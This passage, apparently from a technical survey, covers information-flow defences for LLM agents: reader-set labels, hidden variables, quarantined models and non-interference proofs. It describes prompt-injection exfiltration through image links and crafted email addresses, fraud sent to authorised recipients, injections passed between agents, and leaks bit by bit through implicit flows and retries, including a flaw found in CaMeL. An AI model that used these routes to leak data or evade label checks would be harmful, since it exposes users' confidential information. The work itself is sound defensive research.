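Suppose the agent writes to Priya about her own figures, and a planted instruction makes it add an image link whose address contains those figures. Priya is allowed to read everything in the message, but when her mail program loads the image, it sends the address, including the figures, to the attacker's server. The server is therefore also a channel reader, even though its owner isn't in any recipient field.

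Costa and colleagues deal with this by blocking any message that contains an untrusted link, even if all the recipients are authorised. In their basic planner, the rule also blocks a harmless link that the model copied from an untrusted email. Microsoft suggests treating such links as public channels, which is a little more permissive because a message that contains only public data may still include one.

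The same reasoning applies when an agent fetches a web page. Kim and colleagues count a GET request, the kind a browser makes to load a page, as sending, although web developers regard it as read-only. They cite a case in which OpenAI's agents had permission only to read the web, yet wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents there.

Flowsh therefore treats web servers as readers. For example, a developer can specify that data readable by the user and Alice may go to Alice's own site. But Flowsh doesn't distinguish between pages on the same server, so permission to send company data to GitHub for a private repository would also allow posting it in a public comment there.

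An email address can leak data in a similar way to a link. A message sent to `q3-sales-up-12-percent@attacker.example` reveals the sales figure even if its text is harmless and public, because the sender's mail server passes the full address to the attacker's server to deliver it. The attacker can read the figure even if no such mailbox exists and the email bounces.

The reader check stops this only if it covers the address as well as the text. The address contains something from Priya's email, so its label excludes the attacker. Costa and colleagues state their rule for any argument that carries information out, including the address. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams compares readers only for the text of the post. That is reasonable when the destination must be an existing channel, but a developer who copied the policy for email would leave the address unchecked.

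### Actions that widen an audience

An agent can also disclose information without sending a message, by sharing a file or adding somebody to a channel. Either action adds readers to R without moving the text. If the software takes S′ from a file's access list, the reader check can never approve sharing the file with someone new, such as Marco, because he is not on the list yet.

Costa and colleagues gave each such tool its own rule in their tests. Sharing a file, adding a user to a channel and inviting someone to a Slack workspace needed only the trust check. Adding participants to a calendar event needed both checks. They treated adding text to an existing file as sending a message, since everyone with access to the file can read the new text.

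One of their test tasks shows what happens without the reader check. The user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The call is allowed because the decision to add her comes from the user's request, but nothing checks whether Alice is among the permitted readers of the posts she can now open. The user identified the channel only by its number of messages, so they may not know what it contains.

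A stricter rule would intersect the reader sets of all the posts in the channel and require Alice to be in the result. Each post's label would have to come from its content. If the labels came from the member list, Alice would fail the check every time, for the same reason as Marco with the shared file. Labels like those Flowsh stores with files could support this rule, because they record what went into a text and not just who can currently open it.

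### Recipient allowlists

A recipient allowlist is a simpler safeguard that lists the people or organisations the agent may write to. Nylas recommends one for agents that send email. Its sample code extracts the domain, the part after the @ sign, from each address and refuses the entire email if any domain is not on the list. According to Nylas, most agents in regular use need only one or two domains, those of the company and its customer. The allowlist requires no labels and does not check the content.

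A domain list fails in Marco's case because he works at the same company as Alex, so his address passes and the message with Priya's figures goes through. The reader check refuses the message because Marco is not in S′. Nylas acknowledges that a domain list doesn't catch the wrong person at an allowed domain, and advises developers to run the agent in preview mode for at least 14 days and check the recipients by hand. A list of exact addresses would not help much, because Alex has good reasons to write to Marco about other things.

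The reader check fails when the content is public. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction, and an agent that reads it is told to send a stranger a fake invoice in Alex's name. The invoice contains nothing confidential, so S = U and any recipient passes. The allowlist stops the email because the stranger's domain is not on it. It would also catch an address the model had made up.

The two rules are easy to combine. If A is the set of people on the allowlist, a message that passes both satisfies

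R ⊆ S ∩ A.

For replies, Nylas suggests an even narrower A. The software takes the permitted recipients from the original message and does not let the model choose them, so a planted line in the email cannot add another address. The sender still has some influence, because the sample method also accepts the message's reply-to field, where the sender can put any address. The reader check remains useful here, provided that the software doesn't count the reply-to address as a reader of the data.

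Allowlists work badly for agents that have to contact strangers. Nylas gives the example of a sales tool that writes to any potential customer, and recommends replacing the list with volume limits, human approval and monitoring for unusual recipients. The reader check would allow such a tool's messages as long as it had read only public material, but once it had opened a confidential customer file, every message to a new prospect would fail the check.

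## How can an agent stay useful when every document it reads narrows who it may write to?

In the basic agent loop, everything the model writes carries one running label, the intersection of the reader sets of all data in its context. Suppose Alex's agent works through five emails, and Priya copied her deputy, Dana, on the first.

| Email | Its readers | Context label afterwards | Whom the agent can still write to, besides Alex |
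|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's sales preview | Alex, Priya, Dana | {Alex, Priya, Dana} | Priya, Dana |
| Dana's holiday plans | Alex, Dana, Marco | {Alex, Dana} | Dana |
| Marco's question | Alex, Marco | {Alex} | Nobody |
| Sam's invoice | Alex, Sam | {Alex} | Nobody |
| Company newsletter | Everyone | {Alex} | Nobody |

After three emails, the agent can write only to Alex. It can't thank Sam for the invoice, or even pass the newsletter on to Dana. Security researchers call this label creep. Reading more doesn't help, because the agent may write only to people who are allowed to read everything it has read, and another document can't add anyone to that group. *APPA* includes a proof that once a message has failed the reader check, no further reading can make it pass.

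One response is to divide the reading among several agents, each with its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Most of their experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. An agent that received sensitive data was labelled sensitive from then on. They measured the share of calls that either introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

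Adding agents lowered that share, and so did connecting them directly, because data that travels through an intermediary leaves its label there. With five agents, a central coordinator and four sensitive calls, the share was about five percentage points higher than in the ideal arrangement. But if every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Labels spread even in the ideal arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need ways to relax them.

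The simulation had only two labels, and concentrating the sensitive calls in a few agents reduced the loss. With reader sets, this could backfire, because an agent that handled both Priya's and Marco's emails would have the label {Alex}, which is stricter than the label of either email.

### Why the software assumes the worst

A document can influence a message even when none of its text appears there. Suppose an agent reads Priya's figures, sees that they are bad, and advises Marco to wait a month before asking for a bigger budget. The reply contains no figures, but Marco can guess that they are bad. A program that searched the reply for copied text would find none.

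In ordinary software, a monitoring program can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a language model mixes all its inputs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, write that developers can currently only assume that every label on a model's input also applies to its output.

This assumption is sound but too strict. A thank-you note to Sam would probably read the same if Marco had never written. A designer can avoid the unnecessary restriction by keeping restricted data out of the context or by trying to show that the data did not influence the message.

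### Hidden variables

Costa and colleagues take the first approach in FIDES, the full version of their agent design. FIDES stores restricted data in hidden variables, which are named slots outside the model's context. The model sees the name of a slot and can pass it to a tool, but it doesn't see the contents. The programmer Simon Willison proposed a similar arrangement in 2023, and CaMeL is another system built on hidden data. FIDES hides only the data that would change the context's label:

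1. A tool returns a result with labels on its parts.
2. The software compares each label with the context's label. If adding a part would make the context stricter, the software stores that part with its label and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_email_0.body`.
3. If a list or record doesn't need hiding as a whole, the software repeats the comparison for the items inside it. The model sees whatever passes.
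4. The context keeps its old label.
5. When the model uses a variable's name in a tool call, the software inserts the contents before it checks the call. That argument carries the label of the contents, and the rest of the call carries the label of the context.

With reader sets, the software shows the agent a result with label S only if C ⊆ S, where C is the context's label. At the start of a task C = U, so the software hides every result that isn't public. Once C has narrowed to {Alex}, it shows the agent every email in Alex's inbox, because none of them could narrow C further.

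The last step lets an agent forward a file that the model has never read. In the call `send_message(to="dana", attachment=#read_email_0.attachment)`, the reader check uses the file's own label, regardless of what other emails the software has stored.

However, the model can't base decisions on data it can't see. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same tool calls and final answer would work whatever the data contained. Forwarding Priya's latest attachment is data-independent, but completing everything due today on a to-do list isn't, because the model has to read the list to know what to do. They classified the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack software. The model had to see data before choosing its next call in 5% of the office tasks, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. When the model needs to see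 data, it can call a tool named `inspect`, which copies a variable into the context. The context then takes on the variable's label.

The algorithm can hide data in variables either because the data is untrusted or because of its reader set. Costa and colleagues tested only the first use, so their experiments don't show how well a model works when most of an inbox is hidden for confidentiality.

### The quarantined model

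A model still has to read the emails if Alex wants a summary. In FIDES, the main model can call `query_llm`, which sends a question and one or more variables to a separate, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label combines the main context's label with the labels of all the variables in the query.

If the main context is public, a summary of Priya's email has the label {Alex, Priya, Dana}, while a joint summary of Priya's and Marco's emails has the label {Alex}. Separate queries therefore keep more permitted readers than one large query. With one query per email, the agent could draft replies to all five emails and send each reply to the person who wrote the original.

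A prompt injection can still manipulate the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. The model has no tools, so it can't send anything itself, but its false answer may still end up in a message.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a less restrictive version in which the separate agent may call tools, because the label checks also apply to its calls. The main model receives a labelled result and can't read it without taking on the label.

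*APPA* instead lets an agent branch off a temporary copy of its conversation to do the restricted reading. The copy starts with the parent's label, since otherwise an agent could drop its restrictions by branching. The parent's label stays the same if the agent discards the copy, but if the copy returns a value, the parent takes on that value's label. In *APPA*'s tests, one agent completed about 88% of simulated office tasks with branching and 56.5% without it.

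### One task, two designs

Suppose Dana can't find the attachment to Priya's email. Alex tells the agent to resend it to Dana and answer Marco. The reader sets are the same as in the table, and the attachment has the same readers as Priya's email.

With one shared context, the agent reads both emails and gets

{Alex, Priya, Dana} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Neither message can go out, although Dana is allowed to read the attachment and Marco is allowed to read a reply to his own question. The agent could still send Dana the attachment if it did so after reading Priya's email but before opening Marco's. The reply to Marco would still fail, because Priya's email would still be in the context.

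With hidden variables, both messages can go out:

1. The context contains only Alex's request, with label U. The model asks for Priya's latest email, and the software hides the body and the attachment.
2. The model requests a message to Dana with the hidden attachment. The software inserts the file, whose label is S = {Alex, Priya, Dana}. Since R = {Dana}, the message passes.
3. The model asks for Marco's latest email, which the software also hides.
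4. The model asks the quarantined model to draft a reply to the hidden email. The draft has the label U ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}.
5. The model requests a message to Marco with the hidden draft. Since R = {Marco}, this message passes too.

The reply can't reveal Priya's figures, because the quarantined model never received them. If the main model had passed it both emails, the draft would have had the label {Alex}, and the check would have blocked the reply.

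However, the reply may not be very helpful. If Marco asks for the date of the next sales meeting, the quarantined model can't look it up because it has no calendar, and the main model can't because his question isn't in its context. The main model could inspect his email, which would change the context's label to {Alex, Marco}, and then look up the date in a calendar that Marco may read. It should send Dana's attachment before inspecting the email, because afterwards it would be writing her address in a context that she may not read, and a check that covers addresses would refuse the call.

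### Yes-or-no answers

Sometimes the main model needs only one fact, such as whether Marco is asking for a meeting. FIDES lets the main model restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The software enforces this restriction while the quarantined model generates the answer, and adds the answer's type to its label. A policy can then make an exception for answers that carry very little information.

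An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from a list of eight carries at most three. Free text has no fixed limit. A prompt injection may turn a "no" into a "yes", but it can't use a one-bit answer to pass further instructions to the main model.

*APPA* also accepts restricted answers, including whole numbers within set limits. But such an answer gets a wider reader set only if whoever configured the system has approved this. That caution is sensible, because even a yes or no can reveal the whole secret, such as whether Dana will lose her job.

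Small answers can also add up to reveal an exact value, because n yes-or-no questions can distinguish between 2ⁿ possibilities. Suppose Priya's sales figure is a whole number of thousands from 0 to 1,023. The agent could ask whether it is at least 512 and then keep halving the range. Ten one-bit answers would give the exact figure.

The labels in FIDES don't record how many bits restricted answers release in total. Labels combine by taking the join, and the join of two yes-or-no types is the same yes-or-no type, so a context with ten such answers has the same type label as a context with one. To limit the total, the software would need a separate count of the bits released from each source. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version they tested, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

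### Which inputs mattered?

The other approach lets the model see the data and then tries to remove the labels of irrelevant documents. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed an early method for this. The model first writes a reply y from the full context C. The software then picks a less strict label and keeps only the documents that this label allows, which gives a smaller context C′. It accepts the smaller context if

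q(y | C) − q(y | C′) ≤ λ,

where q measures how well the model predicts the original reply and λ is the loss that the developer will tolerate. Finally, the model writes a new reply from C′ alone, and this reply gets the less strict label.

The last step is important for security because if C′ leaves out Priya's email, the new reply can't quote it, even if the estimate of the email's influence was wrong. The choice of C′ could still reveal a little about the email, because it depended on a reply that the model wrote with the email in its context.

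The search for the least strict label is also unreliable. It is certain to find every suitable label only if extra documents never make the model's predictions worse, and in practice they sometimes do. In experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, the search found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on each of three datasets.

The search can also be slow. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six security levels. Reader sets could make this worse, since just five emails have 32 possible subsets.

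RTBAS selects the relevant parts of the conversation in one pass. It either asks a second model to choose them or uses a small neural network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. It then masks the rest before the main model continues, so only the labels of the remaining parts apply. If a tool call still violates the policy, the user has to confirm it.

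Attention scores are an imperfect guide to which data a tool call depended on. Zhong and colleagues found that 74% to 86% of the scores were below 0.2 for data the call didn't depend on. But 14% of the scores with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude were also below 0.2 for data the call did depend on, so a cut-off of 0.2 would often discard something the agent needed. Since RTBAS blacks out what it discards, such a mistake is more likely to spoil the task than to leak the data.

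Work from 2026 hasn't settled the problem. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives each label a confidence score from 0 to 1 and also counts cases where data affects a decision without appearing in the output. But the reader check must either allow or block each message. If the software kept Priya's email in the context but ignored her label whenever its score was below some threshold, some messages to Marco would leak information from the email.

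*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still calls tracking labels through language models an open problem. It suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each input, changing inputs to see how the agent's actions change, and studying the model's internals. Meanwhile, *APPA* and Kim and colleagues keep the strict rule.

### Planning around the labels

In FIDES, the main model isn't given the policies its calls must satisfy, so it may open a variable it didn't need and block its own next step. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid this. Each tool's description includes the policy for calling it, and the model keeps track of its context's label. Before it opens a variable, it must call a tool named `plan`, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can then accept the stricter label or ask the user to vouch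 for the data.

PRUDENTIA's variables hide only untrusted data. Once the model opens one without the user's endorsement, the software opens all the others, since the context is already untrusted. This shortcut wouldn't suit reader sets, because a context that has lost some readers can still lose more. For example, opening Marco's email would cut a context's label from {Alex, Priya, Dana} to {Alex}. A version for reader sets would have to open variables one at a time and work out which messages to send before opening each one.

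Kolluri and colleagues also decided not to let the model ask for confidentiality labels to be relaxed in general. They argue that whether someone may receive private information depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each call separately.

### Labels that outlast a request

Hidden data also has to stay hidden when the user refers to it later. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who has an agent fetch an invoice on Monday and asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The agent has to find the invoice again without putting its text into the model's context or losing its label.

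SPA stores each result as content, a label and a description of what the result is for. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the descriptions. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and the software tracks the labels through the whole plan. If any step breaks a rule, the software rejects the plan and doesn't let the model revise it. If the plan passes, a retrieval step returns the invoice with its original label.

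The plan's structure affects the labels too. Suppose the agent will write to Marco only if Priya's figures are down. The message then inherits the restrictions on the figures, even if its text is just "Please call Alex", because Marco could infer from receiving it that the figures are down.

With results stored this way, later plans retrieved an available earlier result 89.9% of the time on a version of AgentDojo with several requests per task, compared with 95.4% when the label checks were off. But the checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of this drop to trust labels, because many ordinary tasks use outside data in sensitive actions.

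SPA would also have to change to enforce the reader check. It gives each tool a fixed limit on how confidential its inputs may be, so an email tool has the same limit whether the message is for Priya or for Marco. With reader sets, the limit would depend on the recipients, and a plan written in advance may not yet specify them.

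## What can an attacker still do when every recipient is authorised?

The reader check lets through any message made only from public data, even a fraudulent one. Suppose an attacker plants a line on a supplier's web page that makes Alex's agent write to Dana that Alex has approved the latest invoice and wants it paid today. The message passes, and Dana may send money to a fraudster.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge when they introduce the check that it doesn't prevent prompt injection on its own, because an attacker's text can still influence the tool call. The check only limits the effect, so even an attacker who controls every word the model writes can't have a document sent to someone outside its reader set. The attacker can still choose any data x, any recipients R ⊆ S(x) and much of the surrounding text.

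In the basic agent loop, the attacker's choice of targets also depends on how the planted text arrives. If Sam emails it only to Alex, the context's label shrinks to at most {Alex, Sam} once the agent reads it, and the agent can then write to nobody else. Reading a public web page doesn't narrow the label. Sam could also keep Priya and Dana available as targets by copying them in, but they would then receive the planted text too.

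### Choosing what goes to whom

Alex asks the agent to send Dana the current price list. The company has this year's list and last year's on file, and every employee may open both. An attacker has edited a shared page to label last year's list as current. The agent sends the wrong list, the reader check passes, and Dana quotes the wrong prices to customers.

The page contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would find nothing. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a web browser, calls this data injection. The attacker supplies false data that the agent relies on to decide what to do in the user's own task.

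An attacker can also choose which authorised reader receives a document. Alex and Dana may both be allowed to open a draft reorganisation plan, but Alex may not want Dana to receive it on the morning of her pay review, and the reader set doesn't record that preference.

### Attackers who are authorised readers

Marco is an employee, so he is in the reader set of every file open to the whole company. He could plant a line that makes Alex's agent search for such files, pick out those that mention salaries and email them to him. Each file would pass the check, and Marco could have opened them all himself if he had known where to find them. How much this matters depends on how many sensitive files have been left open to everyone.

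Coarse labels can accidentally include an attacker among the authorised readers. SPIDES, like Flowsh, treats a whole website as one reader, so it may allow a leak within a site, as Zverev and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a customer's account details could end up in a public review on the same shop's website.

### Messages in Alex's name

Some attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark still work when every recipient is authorised. The benchmark scored them as successful, but Costa and colleagues didn't count them as real injections. One kind posts a Slack message that has no links and contains only information every channel member may see. The researchers' rule required a message to pass either the reader check or the trust check, so this one could be sent even though an attacker had influenced it.

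Another attack creates a calendar event with no participants. Only the user sees it, so nothing leaks, but the user now has an appointment that an attacker made up. A third makes the agent enthusiastically recommend a place of the attacker's choice when it answers a travel question. This needs no tool call, so the software has nothing to check.

Costa and colleagues point out that developers can write stricter rules for the first two cases. For the third, a rule could admit only text from trusted sources, but that would make the agent much less useful. The recommendation keeps its untrusted label, as does a summary that an injection has emptied or reworded, so an application could mark either one on the screen or hide it. But if Alex pastes the summary into his own email, his colleagues won't see the mark.

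Blocking links prevents phishing through links, but an attacker can still include a false bank account number or telephone number as plain text. An attacker can also get a human recipient to leak what the agent could not. The planted line might make the agent send Priya's sales preview to Dana, who is allowed to read it, with a request in Alex's name to forward it to the whole sales team. The reader check covers the agent's message to Dana but not what Dana does with it.

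### Injections that travel on

Dana may have her own agent, and the message can contain an instruction for it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines injections that cross from one agent to another. In one case, an attacker plants text in a database. One agent queries the database and passes the result to a second agent, which coordinates the work. Both agents receive the text as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted and keeps it from influencing what either agent does next.

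Planted text is harder to handle when it arrives in an email from a colleague. If Dana's software trusts mail from colleagues, it will label planted text in a message from Alex as trusted. To prevent this, either the original trust label has to travel with the message, or Dana's software has to distrust anything another agent may have written. Reader sets don't help here, because text planted on a public page has the reader set U, and the check lets it pass from agent to agent without limit.

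### What Marco learns from a "hello"

In all these cases, the data itself reaches only people who are allowed to read it. But an agent can also reveal information through its actions, which is called an implicit flow.

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction for Alex's agent to say hello to Marco only if Priya's sales figures are down. If Marco knows about the instruction, even a harmless hello gives him one bit of information about her figures.

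The basic loop stops this message because the greeting inherits the figures' label, which excludes Marco. If sales are up, the agent doesn't try to send a greeting. Marco receives nothing in either case, so he learns nothing.

Hidden variables reopen the gap. Suppose the software has already stored an email from Marco in a variable, and the main model then opens Priya's figures. If they are down, the model requests

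`send_message(to=#email_1.sender, message=#email_1.body)`

Marco gets his own email back. Both arguments have the label {Alex, Marco}, so they pass a check that compares only argument labels. But the decision to send came from a context that Marco isn't allowed to read, and only the label on the call itself records this. A stricter reader check would also require Marco to be in the call label's reader set.

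A missing message can also reveal information. Suppose the agent checks for new email from Priya before it greets Marco. If it finds some, the context's label narrows and the software refuses to send the greeting. If it finds none, the greeting goes out, because software that bases the label only on the emails it found has nothing to restrict. Marco can therefore infer that Priya has written when he gets no greeting. The formal loop of Costa and colleagues avoids this particular mistake because it labels a result according to everything the tool may have read, even if the search found nothing.

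| What Marco notices | Does the reader check stop it? |
|---|---|
| A greeting that the model wrote after reading the figures | Yes, because the text has the context's label |
| A stored message, sent to an address that the model wrote | Only if the check covers the address |
| A stored message, sent to a stored address | Only if the check also covers the decision to send |
| An expected message that never arrives | No |
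| The order in which stored messages arrive | Only if the check also covers the decision to send |
| The time at which a permitted message arrives | No |

These signals add up. If the agent makes n choices among m options, there are mⁿ possible sequences, which can reveal up to

log₂(mⁿ) = n · log₂(m) bits.

Choosing one of eight stored messages four times can convey up to 12 bits, more than the 10 bits in the ten yes-or-no answers that were enough to reveal Priya's exact sales figure. Five different messages can also arrive in 120 orders, so their order alone can convey almost seven bits.

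An attacker can also learn from errors. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a set of proposals for using CaMeL in companies, notes that an error that occurs only under a secret condition leaks one bit each time the program runs. It recommends that tools return success and failure in the same structured form, so that the program can follow the same path in both cases. It also suggests running tool calls in a fixed order and at fixed intervals to counter timing signals. An agent's quick tasks would then probably have to take as long as its slow ones.

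*Ghost in the Agent* tries to detect the influence instead. Before the agent makes a sensitive call, the software replaces a suspect source with a neutral placeholder and asks a model whether the agent would still make the call. In one example, the agent calls `forward_email` only when a malicious email is in its context, so the email must have caused the call. The method needs an extra model query for each source it tests, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate. It also runs only when the agent attempts a call, so it can't detect when the agent decides not to send a message.

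### Two definitions of a leak

A property called non-interference would rule out most of these signals. Take two versions of Alex's data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in things Marco may not read, and write this as d₁ ≈ d₂. Let O(d) be everything Marco can observe when the agent runs on d. Non-interference requires that

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then O(d₁) = O(d₂).

If Marco gets his own email back only when sales are down, his observations depend on sales, so the agent violates the property. The definition covers timing only if O includes it.

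Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy, which ignores the choice of steps. Run the agent on d₁ and record what it does. Let g be the effect that exactly those steps would have on any starting data. The requirement is then

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

In the example, g returns Marco's email to him whether sales are up or down, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. The agent would have taken different steps on the other version of the data, but the definition doesn't require comparing the two sets of steps.

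*Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the property to define what taint tracking guarantees. Taint tracking marks sensitive data and follows the marks as a program copies the data. In the paper's example, a program sets l to 1 if a secret h is zero and to 2 otherwise, then prints l. The output reveals whether h is zero, although no step copies h.

Costa and colleagues call non-interference the stronger property, which is true of the signals it covers. Schoepe and colleagues show, however, that neither non-interference nor explicit secrecy implies the other. For example, a program that prints a secret h if h is zero, and prints 0 otherwise, always prints 0, so it satisfies non-interference. But when h is zero, the program copies the secret to the output, which violates explicit secrecy.

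The loop blocks some messages that don't count as leaks under the formula for agents. Costa and colleagues count only what the tools store as data, and treat the conversation as part of the steps. If the model reads the figures and types them into a message to Marco, the typed figures become a fixed part of g, so the formula registers no leak. The loop still refuses the message because the text inherits the context's label. Schoepe and colleagues note that the strength of explicit secrecy depends on what is treated as data and what is treated as control.

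Costa and colleagues argue that requiring non-interference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any action that outsiders can observe after any tool call that may have read restricted data. For example, Alex's agent could not answer Marco once it had fetched Priya's email, even if the email stayed in a hidden variable. They cite web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, as systems that have also settled for a weaker guarantee.

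Whether it is acceptable to ignore implicit flows depends on who controls the program. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) calls this arguably reasonable for uses such as attack detection, where speed and precision matter more than catching every flow. Schoepe and colleagues warn that it is especially unsafe with malicious code, because the attacker decides which flows to exploit. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is close to that case, because the attacker writes the condition and the agent acts on it.

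*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) uses an intermediate property called observable secrecy, which covers leaks through the branches a program takes but not through those it skips. The basic loop handles "hello" similarly. It catches the greeting that the agent tries to send, but a skipped step may still leak information.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reject the compromise. They argue that explicit secrecy is weakest when data and control are interchangeable, as they are for an agent that writes and runs code, because an attacker can then leak information efficiently through control. They also object that deliberate gaps are hard to audit. When FIDES lets a value through one, a reviewer can't tell from that run whether it was an intended exception or a leak.

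The proposed alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. A program can send text to a model and receive its reply, make a temporary copy of the conversation, clear the conversation, or run code that the model has written. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. The software also keeps a program-counter label for the decisions that led to the current step.

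One of their examples shows what this label is for. The program tells the model to remember that x is false. Then, only if a secret is true, it tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. The software stops the run at the second instruction, because a decision based on a secret is not allowed to add anything to a public conversation. Making the conversation secret at that point would not be enough, because if the secret were false, the program would skip the instruction, the conversation would stay public, and the final answer would reveal the secret.

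Garby and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in CaMeL. CaMeL blocks an email sent directly from a branch that depends on a bank balance. But a program can first set a public flag named `rich` to true, then set it to false unless the balance is high. When the balance is high, the program skips the second step, so the flag keeps its public label and the email goes out.

The guarantee proved for LLMbda is termination-insensitive probabilistic non-interference. It is probabilistic because a model can give different replies to the same prompt, so the guarantee has to compare the probabilities of outcomes. "Termination-insensitive" means that it allows secrets to affect whether a run finishes.

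Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each result that Marco could see, starting from d₁ and d₂. Either may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The property requires a third distribution ω, also with a total of at most 1, such that

μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result.

Suppose Marco gets "hello" in 90% of runs if sales are up and in 70% if they are down, and all other runs stop without a result. Then an ω that gives "hello" a probability of 90% satisfies both conditions. Now suppose he gets "hello" in 90% of runs and "goodbye" in 10% if sales are up, and the reverse if they are down. Then ω would have to give each greeting a probability of at least 90%, for a total of at least 180%, so the program violates the property.

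Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the leak. The statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of their absolute differences) is at most the average of the two probabilities that a run fails to finish. In the first case, the distance is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. If every run finishes, μ and ν must be identical.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that run code from a model, and a computer has checked the proof. The theorem also covers the software that runs the agent, which, like the proof, is written in Lean. Explicit secrecy, as Costa and colleagues state it, assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input.

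LLMbda weakens the argument that non-interference is too strict for agents. Its programs can read restricted data in a temporary copy of the conversation, discard the copy and continue under the old label. With GPT-5.2, an agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of 48 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks, while CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks switched off. But the agent could relabel some untrusted data as trusted, and the hard cases were mostly about whether untrusted data may trigger a payment. The result is therefore weak evidence about an inbox where every email has different readers.

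Under the theorem, a missing message can still leak information. If the software stops every run when sales are down and none when they are up, the property holds, but Marco can infer that sales are down when no message arrives. Work in this field commonly allows a leak of one such bit per run, but repeated runs can leak more. CaMeL retries a failed program in an outer loop that doesn't track labels, so an attacker could ask a new yes-or-no question on each attempt and extract the whole secret. The LLMbda agent instead tests its program on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on the real data.

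The theorem also doesn't cover timing, and it treats tools and data sources as part of the program. It doesn't address the meaning of text either. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this a limit of information-flow defences in general, because a system would have to judge from the wording that the request was suspicious.

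### How serious the remaining attacks are

False messages to permitted recipients are the most serious problem for an office agent. The attacker needs no code or secret signal, and a single message can be enough for fraud. Requiring the trust check as well would stop the message to Dana, because the decision to send it came from an untrusted page. Attacks by authorised readers are a smaller problem if permissions are tight, but become a large one when employees share files with the whole company by default.

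Implicit flows are slow, but they can still leak short secrets. At three bits per message, a 100-kilobyte document would take about 267,000 messages, which somebody would notice. A 128-bit encryption key would take only 43. A single bit can reveal whether Dana is on a list of planned redundancies. The attacker has to get the agent to follow the code reliably and needs a way to observe the result, so these attacks are harder to carry out than one that uses a false invoice.

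The bound is still worth having, because without it one planted line could make the agent send Alex's whole mailbox to a stranger. Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh under the assumption that an attacker fully controls the model's output as soon as planted text reaches it. With nobody available to approve exceptions, Flowsh blocked the attack in all 40 runs. Better-worded injections would therefore not weaken its protection, which doesn't depend on how well the model resists them.

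However, the attacks in that test were all attempts to overwrite a protected file or send private data to the attacker's server. None involved sending a colleague a false message that she was allowed to read, so the perfect score doesn't apply to the fraud against Dana.

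## When may a message go beyond its authorised readers, and who decides?

The reader check allows some messages it should block and blocks some it should allow. An attacker can use a planted web page to send Dana a false payment request, because she is allowed to read every word of it. The check also stops Alex from giving Marco the sales figures, even after Alex has decided that Marco should have them. The trust check instead depends on which data led to the call. As Costa and colleagues define it, the software joins the trust labels on the function name and on every argument, and the call passes only if the result is trusted, so one untrusted argument is enough to make it fail.

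### Four messages and three rules

A developer who has both checks must decide how to combine them. The table applies three possible rules to four messages.

| Message | May every recipient read it? | Is the decision trusted? | Both checks required | Either check suffices | Reader check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex asks the agent to send Dana a file she may open | Yes | Yes | Sent | Sent | Sent |
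| A planted line on a web page makes the agent ask Dana to pay an invoice | Yes | No | Blocked | Sent | Sent |
| Alex asks the agent to send Marco the sales figures | No | Yes | Blocked | Sent | Blocked |
| A planted line in Marco's email asks for the sales figures | No | No | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

(The request to send Marco the figures assumes that the software trusts Priya's email as well as Alex's instruction.)

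Requiring both checks stops the fraud against Dana but blocks much ordinary work. If Marco's email counts as untrusted, an agent that has read it can't even tell him where to park. Alex also can't release anything to a new reader.

If passing either check is enough, the agent may send everything the reader check alone would allow, plus whatever Alex has asked it to release. The false request still reaches Dana under this rule, but Alex can share data beyond its authorised readers without answering a question each time. Costa and colleagues, Kolluri and colleagues, and Microsoft all use the rule for tools that send messages, and they justify it with an idea called robust declassification.

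### What makes a release robust

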